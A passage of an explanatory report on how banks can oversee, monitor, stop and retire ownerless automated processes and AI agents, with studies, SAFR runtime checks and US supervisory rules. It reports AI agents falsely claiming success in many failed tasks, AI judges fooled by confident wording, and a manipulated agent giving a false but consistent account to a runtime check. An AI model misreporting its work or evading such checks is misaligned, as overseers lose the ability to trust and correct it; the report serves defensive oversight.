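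The bank has to keep the results of the targeted checks separate from those of the random sample. The reviewer chose the targeted payments because they looked risky, so their error rate does not apply to the rest.

### How often people miss errors

The 1% limit assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong decision. Experiments on people who check AI agents give good reason to doubt that.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and contained an error that the tests did not catch in the last two. Participants were warned that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the study had results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated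 their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Seeing the agent fail openly seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between.

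If the clerk caught wrong payments at the same 39% rate, a clean sample of 300 would support an upper limit of only about 2.5%, or some 460 decisions. This comparison is pessimistic because the participants were mostly young programmers in a laboratory, and an account number is easier to check than a program. But nobody at the bank knows the clerk's real rate, which the owner could measure by planting 20 known errors among the 300 and counting how many the clerk finds.

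A better screen may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that works through a web browser. In the first, one participant accepted a log that recorded three items added to a shopping cart when the browser showed two. The team then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

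In a larger experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reports that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was designed to be fair. Reviewers who saw one loan at a time would have had little chance of noticing a pattern of discrimination. A look-back on lending should therefore also compare approval rates between groups of applicants.

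### How often automated monitors miss them

A bank with hundreds of agents will want software to do some of the checking, and many firms use a second AI model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues studied a judge that monitored an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the automated pass-or-fail gate flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

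The AI judge wrote notes about suspected faults on 125 of 220 conversations, but none of the notes caused a failure because the developers had connected the gate only to breakdowns and a few fixed tests. Like the e-mails Knight's staff left unread, the notes had no effect. The test conversations included more difficult cases than ordinary customers would produce, which probably made the gate look worse. Human reviewers also made mistakes. When two people read the same 80 conversations, one flagged 15 as defective and the other nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

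A monitor can also seem to work when it is guessing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk to produce 400 labelled runs. A fairly small AI judge was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. But it flagged the clean versions just as often, because the text it was given was identical. A bank that tested such a monitor only on faulty runs might have bought it, believing it could detect these faults.

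None of Advani's five AI judges scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Confident closing language tended to persuade them. A simple text classifier, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.83. For the same number of cases sent to a person, the simple detectors found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge. Stronger models have since replaced the judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current judge may score higher.

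Independent verification looks more promising than either kind of monitor. In Advani's telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, and agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. In the airline and retail tasks, which lacked that check, they did so in 45% and 47% of failures. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

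### Continuing checks and who receives them

After the look-back, the owner keeps a fixed set of old payments with known correct answers and replays it in a copy of the payments system. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of cases whose outcome changes from one version to the next. If the set has 400 payments and the only change is that the agent now resends 12 it used to return, the drift is 3%, and the owner reads those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements.

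The drift measure misses changes within the same outcome. If the agent still corrects and resends a payment but picks a different bank code, the measured drift is zero, so the replay also has to compare the codes. The owner should first run the same version twice to see how many outcomes change by chance.

*Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent is suspended whenever the vendor releases a new version, until it passes validation again. That is reasonable for an agent that moves money, provided clerks can take over its work. But the bank can only apply the rule if it hears about the release, so a weekly replay is still useful for detecting changes the vendor does not announce.

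For the payment-repair agent, the checks might look like this:

| Check | When | Who receives the result | If that person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random decisions compared with the payment system | Daily | Deputy | Goes to the owner the next morning |
| Payments above €10,000 | Before release | Clerk on duty | The payment waits |
| Replay of 400 old payments | Weekly, and after any known change | Owner | The agent passes all payments to clerks |
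| Oldest payment in the doubtful queue | Hourly | Clerk on duty | Goes to the deputy after four hours |
| Attempt to use a removed permission | Immediately | IT custodian | Goes to the custodian's on-call colleague |

Each recipient has to be a named person, not a shared mailbox. Checking ten random decisions a day gives a sample of 300 in 30 days. Each month with no errors in the sample therefore gives a new upper limit of 1% on the error rate, or at most about 60 wrong decisions out of 6,000.

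### What a decision record must hold

Some decisions come back years later. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that spent 18 months helping to decide who could have a loan, until a more accurate model replaced it. Two years later, a lawyer asks why the agent turned down a client's application. The bank still has the refusal on file. To explain it, the bank needs to know what was true on that day:

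| What the record holds | For the refused loan | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with its date | Whether a later fault or fix applies to this decision |
| Instructions | The full text the agent was given that day | Whether it was following an outdated or improper instruction |
| Data seen | The stated income and a copy of the credit report | Whether a figure was wrong or belonged to somebody else |
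| Tools used | Each lookup or calculation, with its result | Whether a step failed and the agent carried on |
| Policy in force | The lending policy as it then stood | Whether the refusal was correct under the rules at the time |
| People involved | Anyone who approved or changed the result | Who can explain it |

The record needs copies of the data the agent used, because a link to the applicant's credit report would open a later version. A snapshot of the agent's final settings shows only how it was configured on its last day. Ordinary system logs are not enough either, since firms often delete them on schedules that meet engineering needs but not legal ones.

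The bank cannot rely on rerunning the old agent, because the vendor may have retired the model, and even the same model might answer differently. Any explanation the agent wrote at the time is worth keeping, but it is weak evidence, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

The records contain customers' personal data, so they need a deletion date. For an adopted orphan, some records may never have existed. If the analyst overwrote the payment-repair agent's instructions without saving earlier versions, the look-back can still show that a payment was wrong, but perhaps not why.

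### Checking before the action: SAFR

A look-back finds errors after the money has moved. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking an agent's actions before it takes them. MAS developed it with banks and technology companies.

Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks what an AI agent proposes to do before it acts. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system checks the agent's identity against a register, then compares the proposed action with a set of controls, including the law, the bank's policies and the customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" then picks one of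 four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or observe, which lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring. The system records every decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that guide the choice: whether the action can be reversed, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Under rules based on these factors, the payment-repair agent could automatically correct a bank code on a €200 payment. The same correction on a €12,000 payment would go to a clerk, and the engine would refuse any change to an account number.

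According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can build the envelope into an agent or intercept the agent's requests with a gateway in front of the systems it uses. The gateway suits an orphan better, since nobody may understand the agent well enough to rewrite it. But the gateway covers only requests that pass through it, so a bank still has to find its orphans first.

SAFR's envelope depends partly on what the agent declares. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker who manipulates an agent could produce a false but consistent account. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that records agent traffic independently, but Advani's results also suggest that independent records are needed. The white paper also criticises the current practice of escalating by e-mail alert or dashboard flag, which sets no deadline and leaves no audit record. Sampling is still necessary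 because an action can comply with every control and still be wrong for the customer.

Firms are free to ignore SAFR, which is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate future rules (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MAS has nevertheless kept building on it. By October, MAS had released open-source software that shows how to implement the framework (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). On 19 November, it announced a test environment for corporate treasury and payments, and a "Know Your Agent" protocol meant to let a bank establish the identity and authority of an agent acting for a customer (The Business Times, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

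## Stopping and retiring a process safely

The invented bank has four choices for each of its 52 orphans. It can adopt the process by finding an accountable owner and letting it continue, or restrict it so that it keeps running with less power to do harm. It can also suspend the process in a way that staff can reverse, or retire it, ending the process and its access for good. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also treats "suspended" and "retired" as separate states, so that nobody confuses withdrawing an agent's access with deleting the agent and its audit records.

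### Adopt, restrict, suspend or retire

The choice depends on how much harm the process could do by making a mistake, how much harm stopping it could cause, and whether staff can undo what it has done.

| Process | If it makes a mistake | If it stops | Can staff undo its actions? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-repair agent | Money goes to the wrong account | Up to 200 payments a day wait for clerks | Only until a payment leaves the bank | Adopt, with fewer permissions |
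| Refund agent | An outsider could collect refunds | Probably nothing, as it last ran seven months ago | Rarely | Suspend, then retire |
| Cash-forecast spreadsheet | The bank borrows too much or too little | Treasury staff have no forecast that morning | Not easily, but staff see the figure before they act | Adopt |
| Branch opening-hours script | The website shows the wrong hours | The website shows old hours | Yes | Suspend, and retire it if nobody complains |

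The harm from stopping a process is the hardest of these to judge. The refund agent looks useless, but it might handle refunds after an annual sale, so the bank suspends it before retiring it. The bank also has to close the web address that lets outsiders start the agent.

Restricting a process is useful when the bank can accept neither its mistakes nor a shutdown. If the bank had needed weeks to find an owner for the payment-repair agent, the agent could have proposed repairs while clerks released the payments. If a vendor runs the agent, the bank needs the vendor's cooperation to restrict it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the two sides agree in advance to narrow an agent's scope when ending its authority would cause large losses. A restricted process may still have no owner, so the bank should set a deadline for adopting or retiring it.

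A bank should test for itself whether it can undo an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public items about AI agents, including research papers, and found that only two clearly described recovery or rollback. The systems may have controls that their makers did not describe, so this does not show how many cannot recover or roll back.

### What deleting the agent leaves behind

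If an administrator had deleted the payment-repair agent from the platform's dashboard on the day the search found it, the agent would have stopped reading rejected payments. But its service account would have kept all 40 permissions, and the key on the server would still have worked, as would any copy the analyst had made.

The agent had also corrected 30 payments that afternoon and scheduled them for the next morning. The payment system accepted them before the deletion, so it still sends them at seven. The analyst had once set up a small program to cover outages. It checks every hour that the agent is running and, if the agent doesn't respond, resends rejected payments uncorrected. At five o'clock it starts doing so under the same service account. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about this kind of program, which starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops. Staff have to disable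 that task before they stop the agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that cancelling an agent's task does not stop work it has already passed on. Ending a program leaves its scheduled jobs in place, and revoking a token may leave other credentials that came from it. In their simulations, an action scheduled before the stop still went through when the controller only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority centrally. It failed once the system receiving the action also refused anything under the old authority. The simulations involved no outside providers, and they show how the failure happens but not how often. The problem may be common, since Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that none of six widely used open-source agent frameworks guaranteed that a stop prevented all later effects.

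The bank should block the agent's account in the payment system as well as on the agent platform. The administrator should not block a shared account until the IT custodian has moved its other users elsewhere. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that serves two separate authorities. Deleting the program to end one authority would also cut off legitimate work for the other.

### The retirement sequence

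Two years later, a new payment system repairs bank codes itself, and the agent's owner decides to retire it. The owner, deputy and custodian work through these steps:

1. **Map what depends on it.** The custodian checks the logs for every program and person that reads the agent's results. The owner asks other departments too, because a log may show an account name but not why someone needs the data.
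2. **Find queued and delegated work.** This includes scheduled payments, requests to other agents and the outage program. The team sorts the work by whether anyone can undo it, and clerks take over the payments.
3. **Reduce it to read-only.** For a month, the agent records what it would have done while the new system does the work. If they disagree, the new system may lack something the agent did.
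4. **Suspend it for a full business cycle.** The custodian disables the service account but keeps the settings needed to restore it. For this agent, the cycle is a year, because of the year-end close.
5. **Revoke the credentials.** The custodian deletes the keys, permissions and registrations in every connected system.
6. **Test that they fail.** The custodian tries the old key and any tokens issued with it against each system, and expects a refusal every time.
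7. **Keep the records.** The bank stores the evidence behind the agent's decisions somewhere that does not depend on the agent's account.
8. **Update the inventory.** The entry stays, marked as retired, with the name of the last owner and the location of the records.

The team has to plan some of the later steps early. *Critical Controls*, government security guidance from NCSC New Zealand, advises checking data-retention rules before disposing of anything. If the custodian leaves the records until step 7, the logs from the agent's last months may already have expired. *Decommissioning assets*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises having a working replacement before taking any irreversible step and testing the rollback plan before starting. It also covers items that become redundant along with the main one. Here that includes the team's test copy of the agent, which may have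 its own key.

The first step will not find every user. When Microsoft moved its own computing to the cloud, it found unrecorded users by switching off servers and waiting to see who complained, which staff called the "Scream Test". About 15% of the machines turned out to be unused, more than Microsoft had expected. In *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management*, the company calls the test crude and says it now uses automated data on how busy each machine is. That data is better for finding idle machines than for judging whether a busy one matters.

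A bank that relies on complaints will also miss dependent systems that fail quietly. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that keeps a customer record current for a renewal system, which reads it every Monday. If the bank deletes the agent, the renewal system still finds a record and sends a quote based on old information, and no one complains because nothing appears broken. During the suspension, the custodian can make such failures visible by moving the agent's last output, so that any program looking for it reports an error. The custodian should do this on a quiet day, with the old file ready to restore.

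Revoking credentials is harder when the agent has passed authority to others. South describes carrying a revocation down a chain of delegated tokens as a largely unsolved problem. Limiting the number of times each token can be used is a partial remedy. A token that allows 50 payments can release no more than 50, however late the revocation arrives. South also warns that an agent may keep its registration and trusted status in other systems after a firm revokes its credentials, so step 5 covers both.

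The final inventory entry can record when the bank disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it, a check suggested by Help Net Security. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still running. An unanswered test should not count as a pass. Zhu and Wang's method reports "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, rather than counting silence as proof that the work has stopped.

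Disputes about what an agent did can arise after it is retired. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that withdrawn AI systems can continue to affect people and decisions, and proposes a decommissioning procedure that would help people trace and contest these effects. A customer whose payment the agent returned in its last week can still complain a year later, so someone at the bank has to be responsible for answering. The agent's last owner is the natural choice, with the duty passing to a successor as it would for a live process.

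### What a kill switch needs

Retirement can take more than a year, but a malfunctioning agent may need to be stopped within minutes. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its router kept trading. A kill switch is a tested way to immediately stop a process and anything it has started.

Someone on duty must have the authority to stop a process. The payment-repair agent's owner and deputy both have this authority, but the bank also needs someone who can act on nights and holidays without a meeting. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that this authority must exist before an incident. The bank should also agree on what triggers a stop. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that most institutions deploying AI have not defined abnormal behaviour. The payment-repair agent handles about 25 payments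 an hour over an eight-hour day, so 60 in an hour could trigger a stop, as could three in a row to an account the bank has never paid.

The switch has to reach everything the agent started. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends keeping a record, outside the agent, of the work it launches or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. With this record, the person on duty could hold the 30 scheduled payments and turn off the outage program before stopping the agent, although the switch cannot recover money that has already left the bank.

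Rehearsing a kill switch shows whether it works. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production is not a control. During a quiet hour, the bank can stop the live agent and measure the time between the order and the last action taken under the agent's account. If the order comes at 10:00 and a payment leaves at 10:07, the switch takes at least seven minutes. A different person should run each rehearsal to check that more than one employee can do it.

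The bank also needs people who can do the work by hand. If a clerk needs six minutes per payment, 200 payments take 20 hours, about a full day's work for three clerks. After two years with the agent, the department may no longer have three clerks who know how. Having clerks process half a day's payments by hand every quarter would keep them in practice and show whether six minutes is realistic.

Without such a fallback, a full stop can cause an incident. Meghji recommends slowing the process first, then narrowing what it may do, then requiring a person's approval, and only then stopping it completely. This suits an agent whose error rate is rising slowly. At Knight's speed, there would have been no time for the earlier stages, so a process that can do great damage in seconds needs an automatic hard limit.

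### How prepared banks are

US supervisors now emphasise kill switches, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), but there is no good figure for how many banks have one. The 72% in American Banker's headline does not measure this. The survey behind it, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), asked 230 respondents, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of these, 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for hostile attacks.

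Wolters Kluwer (2026) misread the result too, in its own press release, which described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

Each respondent picked the weakest of four areas, so the 34% who chose kill switches were not saying that their banks lack one. A bank could have a sound kill switch and even better arrangements in the other three areas. Another bank could have no kill switch, but its respondent would be among the 38% who chose reporting if that seemed worse. The true share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be above or below 34%. The survey also counted people, not banks, and several respondents may work for the same bank. It is fair to conclude that many bankers consider stopping and reporting AI failures to be their weak points.

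Reuters reported on 23 November that some US banks were restricting their agents after OpenAI's July incident. The story relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, and the number of sources varies from point to point.

Reuters cites four sources for limits on what agents can reach and two for restrictions on the credentials they receive. Only one source described limits on how long agents can work and backup plans for when a bank has to shut one down. In the longer version in the Hindustan Times, four sources said banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. One source said banks were limiting how much work an agent can do, and one said they were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

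The evidence is therefore weakest on fallbacks, and a bank that is reviewing its kill switches may not yet have one that works. Until it does, limits on time and volume cap the damage. If the payment-repair agent could handle no more than 250 payments a day, a fault that went unnoticed overnight could affect at most 250 payments.

### Suspending a process when its owner leaves

A bank could also connect the personnel system to the kill switch, so that a process stops automatically on its owner's last day. This would have prevented the 18,000 decisions that the payment-repair agent made without an owner, and nobody would have had to remember to stop it. Managers would have a strong reason to name a successor before the owner left. Stopping the process would also reveal unrecorded users while the owner was still easy to reach.

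Stopping a process could halt something important that nobody knew depended on it. For example, if an analyst leaves on the last Friday of the month and the institution suspends a script under their name that prepares a large customer's salary file, the customer's staff may not be paid on Monday. If a suspended script feeds a fraud check, payments may go through unchecked without raising an alarm. A reorganisation could lead to dozens of processes being suspended on the same day, when the people who understand them are also leaving.

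Staff may also find ways around the rule. A department that has lost a payment run might list its director as the owner of every process, or leave its next script out of the inventory. Either would make the bank's records less reliable.

How these risks compare depends on how often a suspension would stop something vital. The invented division could see about 100 changes of owner a year. If no successor were ready in half of those cases, there would be 50 suspensions a year. The bank would have two serious interruptions a year if one suspension in 25 stopped something vital, and one every ten years if one in 500 did. Those rates are guesses, and a bank would have to measure its own.

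During the notice period, the bank can test each of the leaver's processes by suspending it for a day while the leaver is still there to help restart it. If nothing breaks, automatic suspension on the last day is reasonable. If something does, the bank knows what depends on the process and can restrict it on the last day instead of suspending it. In the payment-repair agent's case, clerks would release every payment until a successor took over. The bank's handover procedure, which lets the leaver's manager hold a process for up to 30 days, would then apply only to processes that had failed the test.

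A one-day test will miss a job that matters only at month-end or year-end, so the owner should also check the finance calendar. When a bank dismisses someone without notice, as Fannie Mae did with Makwana, it has to rely on the inventory's record of the harm that stopping each process would cause. Automatic suspension can't stop a process that is missing from the inventory, because the personnel system has no owner's name to match.

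## What US supervisors treat as a weakness

No federal banking rule appears to mention orphaned processes by name. An examiner who found the payment-repair agent during its 90 days without an owner would have to treat it as an example of a broader weakness, such as poor internal controls, and judge how serious it was. Two developments in the first week of November 2026 affect that judgement. A rule limiting the weaknesses that examiners can formally criticise took effect, and two days later examiners at one agency received a framework for assessing banks' use of AI.

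Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises other state-chartered banks. Banks are legally bound by laws, regulations and orders addressed to them, but not by guidance. The agencies now state this more bluntly than they used to.

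### How an examiner's concern becomes an order

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that they had proposed in October 2025. Under the rule, which OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises, a concern can reach a bank in three main forms:

| Form | What the agency has to establish | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not meet the tests below | Management decides whether to act, and examiners do not expect it to go to the board |
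| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | The practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or could reasonably be expected to. An actual violation of banking law is enough by itself | The bank has to correct the problem |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | The practice is contrary to the same standards, and it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or is likely to | An order to stop, a fine or, in the extreme, the loss of deposit insurance |

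A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts as harm. Financial condition covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, but not damage to the bank's reputation alone.

Suppose the invented bank were a US national bank and its agent had misdirected 180 payments at a cost of $2,000 each. The total cost of $360,000 would be about 0.02% of the bank's $2 billion annual profit. An examiner could hardly call that material, so the bank would probably receive an observation that its management would not have to act on.

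The examiner would have a stronger case if the agent still held all 40 permissions. It could change payee details and approve payments above the normal limit, and a stolen key could cost the bank far more than 180 small mistakes. The rule also lets the agencies consider several practices together, so they could treat hundreds of orphans across a bank as one failure. Either way, examiners have to rely on objective facts and share the basis of their finding with the bank.

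The test is stricter for riskier banks. The agencies must consider a bank's capital structure, complexity, activities and size, and as the risk rises, less harm counts as material. At riskier banks they also examine harm in finer detail, down to particular business lines, products or services, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). A loss that looks trivial against the whole bank's profit could therefore matter if the examiner measured it against the payments business. In a release issued with the rule, the OCC (2026) said it may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

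The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal. The Federal Register (2026) records that some opponents saw weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble and feared that examiners would have to wait until that trouble appeared. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience and that examiners could still make observations about procedures. They also argued that examiners and banks should prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

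Orphaned processes are a hard case for that reply. A missing owner is a process and documentation problem until something goes wrong, and an orphan can be harmless for years, as Knight Capital's disused code was. An examiner who found that code a month before the firm's loss could still have struggled to show that material harm was reasonably foreseeable. The opponents' objection therefore seems stronger for fast processes with access to money than for most paperwork.

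Some courts have used a broader test, which John Horne, a federal regulator of savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new rule requires harm to be likely, and the OCC specifies that a mere possibility is not enough. The rule does not apply to actions against individuals, because the agencies did not want a person's liability to depend on factors such as the size of the bank. An executive could therefore, in principle, face action over neglect that would not meet the new test for the bank.

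The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). A large banking group can therefore face similar tests at its national bank and its holding company, although only the national bank's test is set by regulation.

A violation of law is still a separate basis for a formal finding, and examiners do not need to show financial harm. If an orphaned agent sent customers legally defective notices, an examiner could cite the violation itself. The OCC has proposed narrowing this basis by separating "technical" violations from "substantive" ones and handling the technical ones outside the MRA process.

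### Heightened standards for the largest banks

Since 2014 the OCC has held large banks to stricter governance rules, known as the heightened standards. The OCC can enforce these guidelines because Congress authorised it to set safety and soundness standards as either regulations or guidelines. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* describes the main requirements, which are a detailed risk governance framework that the board oversees, risk limits, a written strategic plan and reliable ways to collect and report risk data.

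The standards give separate responsibilities to front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit, much like the three lines of defence. An orphaned process has no front-line unit answering for its risks. At a bank subject to the standards, an examiner could ask which business unit answers for the payment-repair agent's risks, and it would be a poor answer to say that the IT department runs the server.

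The standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in average total assets. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). Mondaq counts 31 organisations under the present threshold and five under the proposed one. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* gives 38 banks and eight banks. The counts probably differ because one organisation can own several banks.

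Comments on the proposal closed on 2 March 2026. The OCC's August release listed its recent supervisory reforms but didn't mention a final version, so the lower threshold apparently still applied then. Under the proposal, the OCC could still apply the standards to smaller banks that it considers highly complex or especially risky. That power matters because the threshold depends only on assets, and a bank with less than $700 billion can still be systemically important if it is hard to replace.

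### What the model guidance leaves out

US banks managed the risk of their statistical models under guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit smaller ones with unusually complex or widespread models.

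The guidance describes sound practice for a model's whole life. Developers begin with a clear statement of purpose. Experts challenge the result, and they have enough independence and standing to force changes. Validation normally comes before first use, and monitoring continues afterwards, including for vendor models. The bank also names the people responsible for each main activity. A credit model that lost its owner would clearly depart from these practices, because someone has to decide what to do when its forecasts get worse.

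Non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who wants to criticise a bank must therefore meet the harm test or find a legal violation.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. That definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet might perform, and fixed-rule software with no such theory behind it. Footnote 3 excludes generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content, and agentic AI, which covers AI agents. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly changing. The invented bank's processes would divide like this:

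| Process | Does the April guidance cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-repair agent | No | Agentic AI |
| Refund agent | No | Agentic AI |
| Branch opening-hours script | No | Fixed rules |
| Cash-forecast spreadsheet | Depends on its contents | Adding up expected receipts is arithmetic, but a statistical forecast may be a model |
| Model estimating borrowers' chance of default | Yes | Statistical estimate |

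In the invented division, 15 of the 52 orphans are AI agents and 37 are scheduled jobs, spreadsheets, macros and software robots. If four of those 37 contained a statistical forecast, the guidance would cover only those four orphans. It largely excludes the types of process most likely to have lost their owners.

Under footnote 3, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. The bank would therefore decide who owns the payment-repair agent, how often to review its permissions and when to test it. The footnote sets no minimum, so a bank could meet it with a short policy and weak practice.

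The 2011 guidance also asked banks to keep information on recently retired models. The new text describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common industry practice. A model that a bank considers retired but never removed from its servers could therefore drop out of the inventory while it can still run.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the guidance, also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on model risk. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) noted that the OCC was reviewing its expectations on AI. It advised banks to strengthen their controls without waiting for the result.

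### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published its next step on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order that autumn adopted "Super Intelligence", or SI, as the federal government's name for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC uses the term for the technology banks have now, not for machines more capable than people.

The OCC (2026) wrote the framework for its examiners, who may use it to add AI-specific questions to their existing work on models, technology, compliance and operations. It considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, and leaves other AI models to the April guidance. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate risk appetite for it. The OCC expects to update the document regularly. It says it prepared the text with the help of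 AI and that a human then reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has 16 components, grouped under six headings that the OCC calls pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two of them. The last column below applies each pillar to the payment-repair agent as the bank first found it:

| Pillar | Components | Where the payment-repair agent fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Nobody could explain why it returned payments under €20 |
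| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | Nobody had assessed what 40 permissions could do together |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | It held 34 permissions that its daily work did not need |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | It had no owner, and nobody read its decisions |
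| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | A separate program would have resent payments after a shutdown |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | The bank could not fully explain past decisions if the analyst had overwritten the old instructions |

The OCC's overarching principle is that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. Banks and examiners may classify risk by those consequences, by how much authority the system has and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

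The OCC's approach suits orphaned processes well because it ranks an old script that releases refunds above a more advanced drafting assistant. The framework includes an illustrative four-tier scale. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers uses with possible customer or financial impact and significant autonomy. The payment-repair agent would probably have been in Tier 1 when the bank found it.

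The OCC's example leaves unclear which document covers a scheduled job that releases payments by fixed rules. The April guidance excludes it as fixed-rule software, and the November framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems. Whether a bank calls the job a "rules-based agent" or plain software could determine whether anyone applies the framework to it. The possible loss is the same either way, so the bank should apply the OCC's reasoning whichever term it uses.

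Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework suggests the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, supported by a complete inventory. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the inventory may link each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements. An entry with all of those fields would have exposed the payment-repair agent if somebody had checked the owner's name against personnel records. Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component includes no step for when an owner resigns.

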